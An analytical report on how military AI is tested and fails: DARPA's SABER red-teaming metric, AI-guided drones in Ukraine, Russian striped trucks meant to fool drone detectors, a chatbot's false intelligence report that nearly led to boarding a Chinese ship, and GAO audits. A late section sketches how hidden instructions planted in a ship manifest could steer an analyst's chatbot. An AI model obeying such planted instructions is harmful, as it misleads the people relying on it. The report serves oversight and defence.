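effectiveness = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and *C* is its cost, both scaled between 0 and 1. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises. An attack scores well if it does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply.

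For example, an attack that slows a vehicle from 10 to 8 miles per hour has a *P* of 0.8. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and the three weights are equal, the score is 1.67. If the red team then halves the time and the cost but slows the vehicle no further, the score rises 38 per cent to 2.31. DARPA's target for the last experiment in each exercise is 40 per cent above the starting score, so the team could almost reach it without making the attack any more harmful.

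Counting time and money makes sense because an enemy can use a quick, cheap trick more often. But judging how fragile the vehicle is requires *P* on its own, which cannot be worked out from a published improvement in the combined score. The percentage also depends on the starting point, so a team that began with poor tools could improve by 40 per cent and still be weak.

Average speed has a similar limitation. Losing two miles per hour may not matter to a vehicle carrying water to a rear base, but it could be fatal to one crossing a road between artillery salvos. SABER at least measures something soldiers care about, so its results are closer to strategic consequences than an image classifier's accuracy is. To get closer still, an exercise would have to include the unit waiting for the supplies and an enemy ready to exploit the delay.

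### The schedule and the contractors

DARPA's SABER program is scheduled to last 24 months: four months of preparation, nine of ground tests, nine of air tests, and two to write up the results. The ground and air tests each include four experiments of about a week. The first experiment measures what the red team can do with existing tools, and the others, in the third, sixth and ninth months, test new ones. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point.

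Lockheed Martin's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028 and is worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which also records 51 bids. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on the same day, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware leads the work on physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company. A government team will choose and carry out the attacks and assess their effects.

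The three contracts total about $12.6 million, less than a thousandth of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy in fiscal 2026. The comparison is rough, because there may be other contractors and the government team has its own costs. Finding a flaw also need not cost as much as building a fleet. Still, one small programme can attack only a few of the systems that the larger sum would pay for.

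If the schedule began with the February contracts, the first three experiments of the ground exercise were due in June, August and November 2026. The last would follow in February 2027, and the drone tests would run from March to November 2027. No results were public by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experiments took place on time or whether the attacks worked.

RACER's vehicles have also taken part in simulated combat. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes one exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which four of them searched for an enemy. They moved and detected targets autonomously, and a person had to approve any shot. One fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. DARPA called the vehicles ready for other missions, such as carrying ammunition, and planned more tests with serving soldiers. The article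 gives no rate of missed or false targets. If SABER does use RACER vehicles, DARPA was rehearsing attacks with them before the public had seen any evidence of how easily an enemy could mislead them.

### Which results become public

Trials can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss, because they test the whole system. A camera may shake on a rough track, two sensors may give conflicting readings, or a crew may switch off an alarm that keeps sounding. Trials can also show that an attack that looks serious in the laboratory has little effect in the field, for instance because the vehicle's laser detects an obstacle that its camera missed.

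A field trial covers only a few conditions, and each run takes time and money, so simulation can help decide which conditions to try. *White paper* (2026), a proposal for using civilian research in defence, describes software called OpenSBT that searches simulated traffic for situations where automatic braking fails. The same kind of search could look for jamming or false signals that defeat a drone's navigation. The proposal lists jamming, spoofing and loss of sensors as "next steps", so this use is plausible but not yet tested.

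Companies usually choose which of their results to publish. Overland AI, which grew out of university research for RACER, sent four vehicles to an exercise with the 82nd Airborne Division. *Overland AI Completes Successful Deployment with 3rd Brigade, 82nd Airborne Division* (2026), the company's announcement in ASDNews, reports that the vehicles cut supply delivery time by about half and drove eight kilometres to a sniper team with an opposing force nearby. Those are useful achievements under fairly realistic conditions, but the published results are all successes and omit how many runs needed a person's help.

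A single successful test is weak evidence that a system is reliable. In a closed test in California, the start-up Scout AI had its software find an unarmed truck and destroy it with an explosive drone, according to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. A large model planned the mission and passed tasks to smaller ones on the vehicles. The company expected to need at least another year before the system was ready for use. Nobody outside the company knows whether Scout AI needed more than one try. If a system works only 30 per cent of the time, its makers still have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one success in five tries to show investors and generals.

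The published failures are a selective sample too. Simpson used the missile recogniser to argue for better training data, and DARPA stresses unknown risks in documents that justify a programme to study them. The story of the Marines spread partly because it is funny, while routine successes, such as detecting people who are walking normally, are rarely written up. Counting the public successes and failures therefore cannot show how often military AI fails.

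Secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence. Participants in SABER's exercises need security clearances, and contractors must get DARPA's approval before they publish. These restrictions have a good reason, since a detailed report of a successful attack would show an enemy how to carry it out. But DARPA could publish the number of attempts, the loss of performance and how much access the attackers had without describing the attacks. Without such figures, a lack of bad news could mean that the vehicles held up well or that the results were too alarming to release.

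## AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

War tests military AI more harshly than any trial, but it is not a controlled experiment. A Ukrainian unit may receive AI-guided drones in the same month as better pilots and new tactics, while the Russians opposite it move some jammers and lose others. If the unit then hits more trucks, the software may be the reason, or it may have contributed little. Both sides also choose which videos to publish, so reports from a war are at least as selective as those from trials.

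### How jamming created demand for onboard guidance

Most small strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the steering commands both travel by radio. A jammer transmits strong noise on the same frequencies, so the receivers cannot pick out the real signals.

Russia jams Ukrainian drones in two ways, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger installations disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too, and hills or buildings can also block the signal. Even a good signal may reach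 the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck driving at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres.

A fairly simple program can overcome the portable jammers. A drone flying at 90 km/h covers 250 metres in ten seconds, so if it can track the right vehicle with its own camera for that long, it can fly that distance without the radio. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how this works. The pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck's movement, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. The module, a camera and a small computer, costs $50 to $100.

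With some modules, a person chooses the target, such as a truck, and the software only has to track it. Others also recognise vehicles and suggest targets. Bondar reports that their range in combat has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and to two kilometres in the best conditions.

This kind of AI guidance was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting came into wide use on FPV drones in 2025. In 2026 it spread to the fixed-wing drones that Ukraine uses for "middle strikes" on roads and supplies well behind the front.

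Drones that attack targets deep inside Russia first have to cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide. To navigate without GPS, some compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. But a pilot still flies most of the final approach by hand on the Lyutyi, the drone that reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian refineries. A Russian security source cited by the defence publisher Janes said in September 2026 that most of the drones striking Russia fly autonomously on pre-programmed routes, but following such a route doesn't require AI.

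### What the hit rates measure

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. She bases this on interviews, and says that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. Their agreement is some evidence, but the companies sell these systems and the soldiers want more of them, so both have a reason to overstate the improvement.

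The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar writes that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without AI. For them, a rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times higher, a far smaller improvement than for a beginner. The larger gain for beginners may be the technology's main benefit, since an army that loses experienced pilots can train new ones to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

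"Success" is loosely defined here. Operators told CSIS they expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", meaning it will probably strike the tank but not necessarily a weak spot. A drone that damages a tank's tracks and one that destroys the tank may both count as successes.

The success rate also depends on when the counting starts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 50 get close enough for their pilots to lock on to a target, and 75 per cent of those hit it. Counted from the lock, the success rate is 75 per cent. Counted from launch, it is 37.5 per cent, because the drones that crashed or lost contact on the way count as failures. A company would prefer the first figure, but a supply officer who has to replace the drones needs the second. Bondar reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits her success rates well if both are counted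 from launch.

DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar result, a rise from 20 to 80 per cent in preliminary data from one brigade. But the brigade used a module from The Fourth Law, a company Bondar had interviewed, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

Pilots disagree about how well AI targeting works. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report, a pilot with the call sign Mex hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said there was "absolutely no way" he could have reached it without AI guidance. But Bohdan, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with a vehicle moving over rough ground. Both may be right about the systems and targets they know. A brigade could learn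 much more by fitting the AI module to every second drone and comparing the share of launched drones that hit their targets with and without it.

Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic ones instead. These drones send video and receive commands through a thin cable that unrolls behind them, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired a Ukrainian committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that the cable had proved far more effective. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Still, a commander deciding what to buy should compare AI-guided drones with cable-guided ones as well as with drones vulnerable to jamming.

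### Sorting AI failures from other failures

When a drone misses, the video often doesn't show why. Some well-known disappointments had little to do with AI. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine its X2 drone, which was built to military requirements from the early 2010s. American forces faced little jamming then, so the drone used fixed radio frequencies. Russian jammers broke its connections and shortened its range, and the company's reputation suffered. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a model that could resist jamming.

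DW, the German broadcaster, watched a Ukrainian crew prepare an HX-2, an attack drone made by the defence company Helsing. The technicians had trouble connecting it to the ground station, and there were more problems at launch. Helsing said that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer DW's question about the drone's hit rate.

The clearest possible example of an AI failure involves a Russian Lancet-3 drone. In footage from January 2024, the drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. It is uncertain whether AI was at fault, because Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet-3 was.

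| System | What went wrong | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Skydio X2 | Lost contact and range under Russian jamming | Radio link |
| Helsing HX-2 | Trouble with the ground station and at launch | Equipment or ordinary software |
| Lancet-3 | Locked on to a vehicle, then hit debris | Tracking software, if the lock was automatic |
| System tested by Bohdan's unit | Did badly with vehicles on rough ground | Tracking software, or a camera and computer too weak for it |

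It is just as hard to tell how much AI contributes to a success. A popular Ukrainian targeting system, the VGI-9, has a cruise control that holds a drone's height, speed and direction while it passes through a jammed area. Bondar writes that this feature alone significantly improves the chances of success. An ordinary autopilot can hold a course, so some of the gain people attribute to AI may come from much older technology.

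### Decoys, zebra stripes and retraining

Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys. Bondar writes in one passage that AI counters decoys that can fool the human eye, and in another that decoys confuse both algorithms and operators. Both statements can be true if a decoy works until engineers have collected enough pictures of it to retrain their models. Her Ukrainian sources retrain their models often, and they prefer small models because these need less data and run on cheap chips.

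The best figure for the speed of an update comes from Ukraine's Zvook network, which uses microphones and AI to recognise approaching missiles and drones. When Russia introduces a new type, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the sensors remotely. Either side can reproduce the other's drone hardware within weeks, according to Bondar, but encryption makes it much harder to extract the AI software from a captured drone. The VGI-9 also needs a PIN code before each mission. If these protections hold, Russian engineers can't easily study the Ukrainian models and have to guess what would fool them.

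In the spring of 2026, pictures appeared of Russian trucks covered in black and white stripes. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* said the stripes were meant to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. The drone in question was probably the Hornet, which is American-made and costs about $6,000. Its operator picks an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it without further steering.

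Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said that a detector may have learned to associate Russian trucks with forest green paint and the letter Z. If its training data included no stripes, he said, they "would certainly have an effect" on its performance. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, also thought the painted stripes might work better than many people realise. An opponent who uses them is deliberately causing distribution shift, as the Marines did with their cardboard box, and does not need to know the model's parameters.

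Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukrainian engineers would need thousands of images of striped trucks to retrain the detector, and the Russians could then change the paint. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared. If Russia repainted its trucks every month and Ukraine needed a week to retrain, as it does for sounds, the paint would help for about a quarter of the time. If collecting the images took three weeks, the paint would help for most of the month. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said that both sides were adapting continuously, but gave no details.

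The stripes probably don't save many trucks, because people still authorise the strikes and can easily recognise a striped truck. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article, quotes an assessment by the publication Defence Express that the paint would have only a slight psychological effect and that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice it. But the human check depends on someone looking, and RFE/RL writes that the Hornet could let one operator oversee several drones at once, which would leave less time to look for trucks that the software misses.

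No published count shows whether striped trucks survive more often than plain ones. Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, recorded 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, according to Lrytas, but that total isn't enough to compare survival rates. Analysts would need to know how many striped and plain trucks used the same roads, and how many of each the drones attacked. They would also have to consider that Russia may have painted its most valuable trucks or those on the most dangerous routes.

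### Maven and language models in the Iran war

Hegseth promised that American forces were using "every tool of AI" in the war against Iran, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The most important of these tools for choosing targets was the Maven Smart System. Descriptions of the software suggest roughly how a target passed through it:

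1. Satellites, drones and other sources supplied images and reports.
2. Recognition software marked possible targets on the screen.
3. Staff compared a marked object with other intelligence. A language model could search and summarise the reports at this point. Maven used Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was in dispute with the Pentagon that year.
4. The system recommended a weapon and munition for each target.
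5. A person approved or rejected the strike.
6. After an attack, staff used the system to track the result.

The language model's place in this sequence is partly inferred from what such models do well, and it affects what kind of error to expect. If recognition software mistakes a water tanker for a fuel truck, an analyst can look at the picture, but if a language model merges reports about two buildings with similar names, its summary may look sound, and the analyst has to open the original reports to find the mistake. By the fifth step, the person who approves the target may see only one name and one set of coordinates.

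American forces reportedly hit about 1,000 targets in 24 hours and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days during the war in Iran. These figures presumably come from the United States, which alone has a full record of its strikes and had an interest in appearing fast and effective. The two figures may not be comparable, because one target can be struck several times.

Neither number measures how much AI contributed. Maven can reportedly produce 1,000 recommendations in an hour, so at a rate of 1,000 targets a day, aircraft, munitions and approvals probably limited the campaign more than the supply of suggested targets did. Armed forces also list fixed targets such as air bases long before a war, so staff may have chosen many of the first day's targets without a model's help. To measure Maven's contribution, the Pentagon would have to say how many targets the system found first and how long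 staff would have taken to find them without it.

The counts also leave it uncertain how well people checked the targets. If 20 people split 1,000 targets in a day and each worked for 12 hours, they would have about 14 minutes per target. That is far more than the 72 seconds implied by the hourly rate, and enough to look at a second source. But targets don't arrive evenly, and people may have little time to check a mobile launcher before it moves.

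No public inquiry has traced a wrongly struck target in Iran to an AI error. With 13,000 strikes, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 mistaken strikes, so the campaign probably had some. Maven's 60 per cent accuracy in the 2024 tests can't be used to estimate how many, because the tests measured single detections before people reviewed them and compared them with other sources.

Investigators would have trouble telling AI errors from other errors. Suppose a bomb hits a school in a building that once belonged to an army unit. The recognition software may have misread an image, but the target list may also have been out of date, or the bomb may have missed a target next door. If the list was out of date, an AI system that copied the old entry into a new recommendation would have repeated a human mistake and perhaps made the information look more recent. To tell these cases apart, investigators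 would need the original image, the model version, its output and a record of what the approving officer saw. They would also have to ask whether staff without AI would have chosen the same target.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran who used its language model, Claude, to collect information about American naval forces, as Schuler reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). The actor built a program that could identify and track naval positions from public information, such as ship and aircraft transponder identifiers, and had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems. These were attempts to find ships and break into ordinary equipment, and Schuler does not mention any attempt to deceive an American AI system.

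### The Chinese ship

The best-known AI error of the war nearly led American forces to board a Chinese vessel in spring 2026, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published on 18 September 2026. China was not fighting in the war. The report relied on four unnamed sources, and the later accounts are all based on it, so they do not make the story any more certain.

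It began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about it. Schuler writes that the chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted signals. Its answer was that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

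The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. They have some reason to, because such a report normally takes hours of work by someone who has read the sources, but the AI could reproduce its layout and tone without that work.

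The report caused immediate alarm. All four sources told CNN that the military prepared to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

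Several important facts are still unknown:

- CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Nor did it say where the ship was going, as an AFP report notes in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).
- Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot, or said whether it was a commercial product or a government system.
- The published accounts do not explain what made officials look again. If a second check is routine before every boarding, the safeguard worked, though late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, it nearly failed.
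- The military has not given its version. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about the report.

According to Schuler, the chatbot combined the classified and public information, but according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it both. A chatbot that could search classified holdings by itself was presumably part of a government network. If the analyst typed in the classified information, the analyst could have used almost any chatbot, including one that should never have received that information. The difference may matter more for secrecy than for accuracy. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* quotes a former senior official who told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies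 of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination and writes that the system made up its conclusion, but a model can also go wrong without inventing anything. Suppose that the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which many factories use but which can also be used in enriching uranium. A model could correctly answer that the pumps might belong to a nuclear programme, and a second model, asked to write a crisp report, could state that they do. The remedy would then be to keep the uncertainty in the final text rather than to prevent invented facts.

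Human analysts have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993 American officials accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. That episode did not start a war. One source told CNN that the false report of 2026 "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what might have followed. The risk was probably higher in 2026, since American forces were fighting nearby and planned an armed boarding. Still, the Yinhe case makes it hard to argue that only AI could have caused the 2026 mistake. AI clearly reduced the effort involved, since one person could produce a convincing report without working through the evidence.

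Participants in the automation bias experiments could see where their advice came from, but the officers who acted on the report seem to have learned only at the end that a chatbot was involved. They trusted a colleague's report, which is usually sensible. A label showing which conclusions came from a model, with links to the sources, might have prompted the check several steps earlier.

CNN's sources thought the problem went beyond one analyst. One said AI hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials described pressure to produce intelligence faster, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Agencies also use different tools and safety rules, with no common standard for verifying what the tools produce. These are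 the impressions of people who chose to speak to a reporter, perhaps because they were worried. Comparing how many reports agencies had to withdraw before and after they adopted AI would provide much better evidence.

### Could an enemy have done it?

Nothing in the accounts of the ship case suggests that China, Iran or anyone else manipulated the chatbot, and the error would be serious even if no opponent ever learned of it. But the case does suggest a way to attack. Shipping companies and freight agents write manifests, so people outside the government control some of the text that an analyst may give to a model. Someone who wanted a clash between Washington and Beijing could falsely list suspicious goods on a manifest or hide instructions in an attached document. False goods could also fool a human reader, so only the hidden instructions would be an attack on AI specifically. That attack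 would succeed only if an analyst put the document into a chatbot and nobody checked the answer in time.

AI in Ukraine faces a determined opponent, unlike in the ship case. Russia hides and disguises its vehicles, and at least some of the disguises seem aimed at software. However, these are tactical contests over single trucks and guns, and no published hit rate shows how the disguises affect AI.

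The striped trucks come closest to supporting all three claims: that an AI system errs, that an opponent can cause the error, and that the error changes the outcome of a conflict. Experts expect the paint to degrade a detector that hasn't been trained on it, and Russia appears to have chosen it for that reason. The supply routes also matter to the wider war. Lrytas reports that middle strikes quadrupled between February and May 2026 and played a decisive part in stopping Russia's planned spring and summer offensive. If the paint had kept drones from detecting the trucks during that campaign, it might have changed the course of the fighting. But there is no public evidence that it saved even one truck, and the strikes kept increasing as the campaign became important.

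No public case shows all three. Outsiders might never hear of a successful deception, because the drone's owner might not notice it and the army that hid the trucks would have reason to keep quiet. A sudden failure of hundreds of drones would be much harder to hide, because soldiers on both sides film the war constantly. Nobody has reported one, which is some evidence that such failures are rare among the drones now at the front.

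The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence about the American armed forces. AI guidance has been common in Ukraine only since 2025, and pilots there still choose most targets themselves. Ukrainian units also use modules and drones from many companies, so they are less likely to share one flaw than the many American units that use Maven.

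## Audits, testing capacity and dependence on suppliers

The Pentagon can't rely on wartime losses to reveal the flaws in its AI, because it may never learn that an opponent hid a truck from one of its drones. It has to look for the flaws, which takes skilled testers, access to the models and officials who can delay a system that fails. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has examined parts of this work in several reports since late 2025. Its auditors question officials and read policies and contracts, but they don't test models by attacking them, so their findings are good evidence of how well the Pentagon can search for flaws but much weaker evidence of how many there are.

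### Ten projects out of several hundred

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026, examines Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on six tenets from a May 2021 memorandum. Defense One (2021) listed them as disciplined governance, troops' trust, risk management throughout a product's life, Responsible AI principles in the requirements, cooperation at home and abroad, and an educated workforce.

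GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and asked an official in each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The table gives answers reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ. It also shows the range each answer would imply for the whole department, at 95 per cent confidence, if the 10 projects were a random sample.

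| Official's answer about the project | Out of 10 | Implied share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26–88% |
| Requirements did not match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| Did not know whether continuous monitoring would follow deployment | 3 | 7–65% |

These ranges are very wide, but they still understate the uncertainty because the sample was not random. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) repeats GAO's caution that 10 cases cannot show how common a problem is. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher.

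The first answer may be more reassuring than it seems, because a team that has identified a risk has at least looked for one. The other four officials said their offices had found no risks. Since every learned model makes errors, either those projects were harmless or nobody had looked very hard, and the survey does not show which.

If a contract has no requirement covering unfamiliar conditions, the supplier can fulfil it with a fragile model. Models also need monitoring after they pass their tests, because they can get worse when the enemy changes vehicles or the seasons change. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so the three officials who didn't know about monitoring may not have had to decide yet.

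The survey ran from June to August 2025, about five months before Hegseth's memorandum on speed, so the memorandum can't have caused the gaps the survey found. The answers also don't show whether the memorandum has widened those gaps.

GAO's staffing figures do not depend on the sample. A 2023 memorandum gave the Responsible AI Division, part of the CDAO, 10 positions, but only three were filled by February 2026. According to GAO, the division's task was to simplify rules and to speed adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. The department's 2022 plan leaves most of this work to the services and agencies, and three people could not have done it alone for 378 uses of AI. But the services and agencies wanted more help than they got. The council through which they share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of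 them said they had problems in that period that collaboration could have eased.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the report, includes two complaints that bear directly on finding flaws. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous software runs. The Air Force said that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models.

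By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The count is only a rough measure of progress because it weights appointing an official the same as building a test tool. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was restructuring. No law or formal instruction obliges anyone to follow the tenets, which Czyz described to NPR as "a memo, right, at the end of the day."

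### Fewer independent testers and more rules

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a programme's own managers would report on whether a weapon works in combat conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

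The office mainly reviews tests that the services carry out, and the services kept their own test agencies, so the cut did not halve the Pentagon's testing. But those agencies belong to the organisations that buy the weapons, and with half the staff, the office can question fewer of their test plans. AI adds to the work because a model may need a new evaluation after every update.

Testing need not slow a programme down. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a December 2025 GAO report that compares the Pentagon with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly during development, use detailed computer models of the product and ask users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but the rules for the programmes that take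 most of the weapons budget largely did not. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one, that the Navy write continuous user feedback into its test plans. The Navy replied that its policy already directed programmes to work with fleet operators.

Congress has meanwhile added duties through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act gave the department 180 days to write a policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must cover tampering with models, hidden instructions in prompts, theft of models and attacks through suppliers, and it must set standards for testing and monitoring. The act also ordered a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models across the department. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because they are statutory. But the act sets no score that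 a model must reach before a unit may use it. In early December 2026 lawmakers had not finished the act for fiscal 2027, so any testing rules in its drafts had no legal force.

The department's own guidance on AI-assisted software, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires programmers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it as thoroughly as code that a person wrote, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so that if a model turns out to insert a particular flaw, engineers can find the programs it helped to write. The guidance would not have applied to the analyst who nearly sent a boarding party to a Chinese ship, because that analyst was working with text rather than code.

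### Buying models that the buyer cannot inspect

The Pentagon buys most of its language models from companies, so its contracts determine much of what it can test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including four purchases by the Department of Defense. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies signed between 2018 and early 2025. Like the October survey, this sample cannot be generalized to all purchases.

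Vendors sometimes offer agencies AI that nobody asked for. When the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, was acquiring software to track building maintenance, the vendor added a chatbot. Accepting what a vendor offers is quicker than deciding what is needed and finding a supplier, but the contract may then contain no terms on AI. GAO warns that this raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. Without a contractual right to test the chatbot after each update, the agency may notice a decline only when users complain.

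In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. Agreements of this type are generally exempt from federal purchasing rules. They save time and attract companies that avoid government work, but they do not automatically include the usual protective clauses, so officials have to think of each one they want. Knowing what had gone wrong before would help, but GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing clauses had worked. The agencies' policies did not require it, and all four agreed to change that.

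Writing a good clause also requires someone who understands the product. ExecutiveGov reports that officials told GAO they had too few data scientists who could judge vendors' proposals and measure how well a system performs. The Pentagon does not know exactly how many such people it has. GAO had earlier recommended that the department set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. That recommendation was still open in GAO's records, and the department had said it needed more money to do the work.

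### Thirty days to test a new model

Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That allows time for some useful testing. An evaluator can put thousands of stored questions to a new model in a day and compare its answers with the old model's. Evaluators need to see the model complete about 3,000 tasks without a failure before they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 tasks. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each answer, judging them all takes 500 hours, or two and a half weeks for five people working full time. They would then have just enough time to report a serious fault, but probably not to wait for a repair and repeat the tests.

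Testing against deliberate attacks is harder to fit into a month. Testers may find a successful attack in an afternoon, but if they find none in two weeks, a rival with two years may still succeed. A month is also too short for trials with troops in different seasons, and even SABER's red team has nine months for each of its exercises. Hegseth's single one-month deadline may therefore be long enough for a model that drafts routine letters but far too short for one that ranks targets.

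The number of releases adds to the burden. If three suppliers each released a model every six weeks, testers would receive 26 a year and have to start on a new one every two weeks while still working on the last.

Officials appear to have delayed at least one launch to finish testing. OpenAI said in mid-June 2026 that ChatGPT would join the GenAI.mil portal in July, according to ExecutiveGov. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing". But this was a new supplier's first approval for the portal, and an update to an approved product may go through much faster. Security tests also mainly check whether intruders can get in and data can leak out, so a model can pass them and still make up facts, such as a ship's cargo.

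An executive order that Trump signed in June would give the government 30 days to review the most advanced models before their release, according to Engadget's *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*. If military testers took part in that review, they could have up to 60 days to test the models before Hegseth's deadline.

The seven pace-setting projects also had a deadline, with first demonstrations due in July 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed it. The delay may mean that engineers found faults and took the time to correct them, or that the work was simply late. There seems to be no public record of individual waivers by the Barrier Removal Board, so outsiders cannot tell how many testing rules it has set aside, if any.

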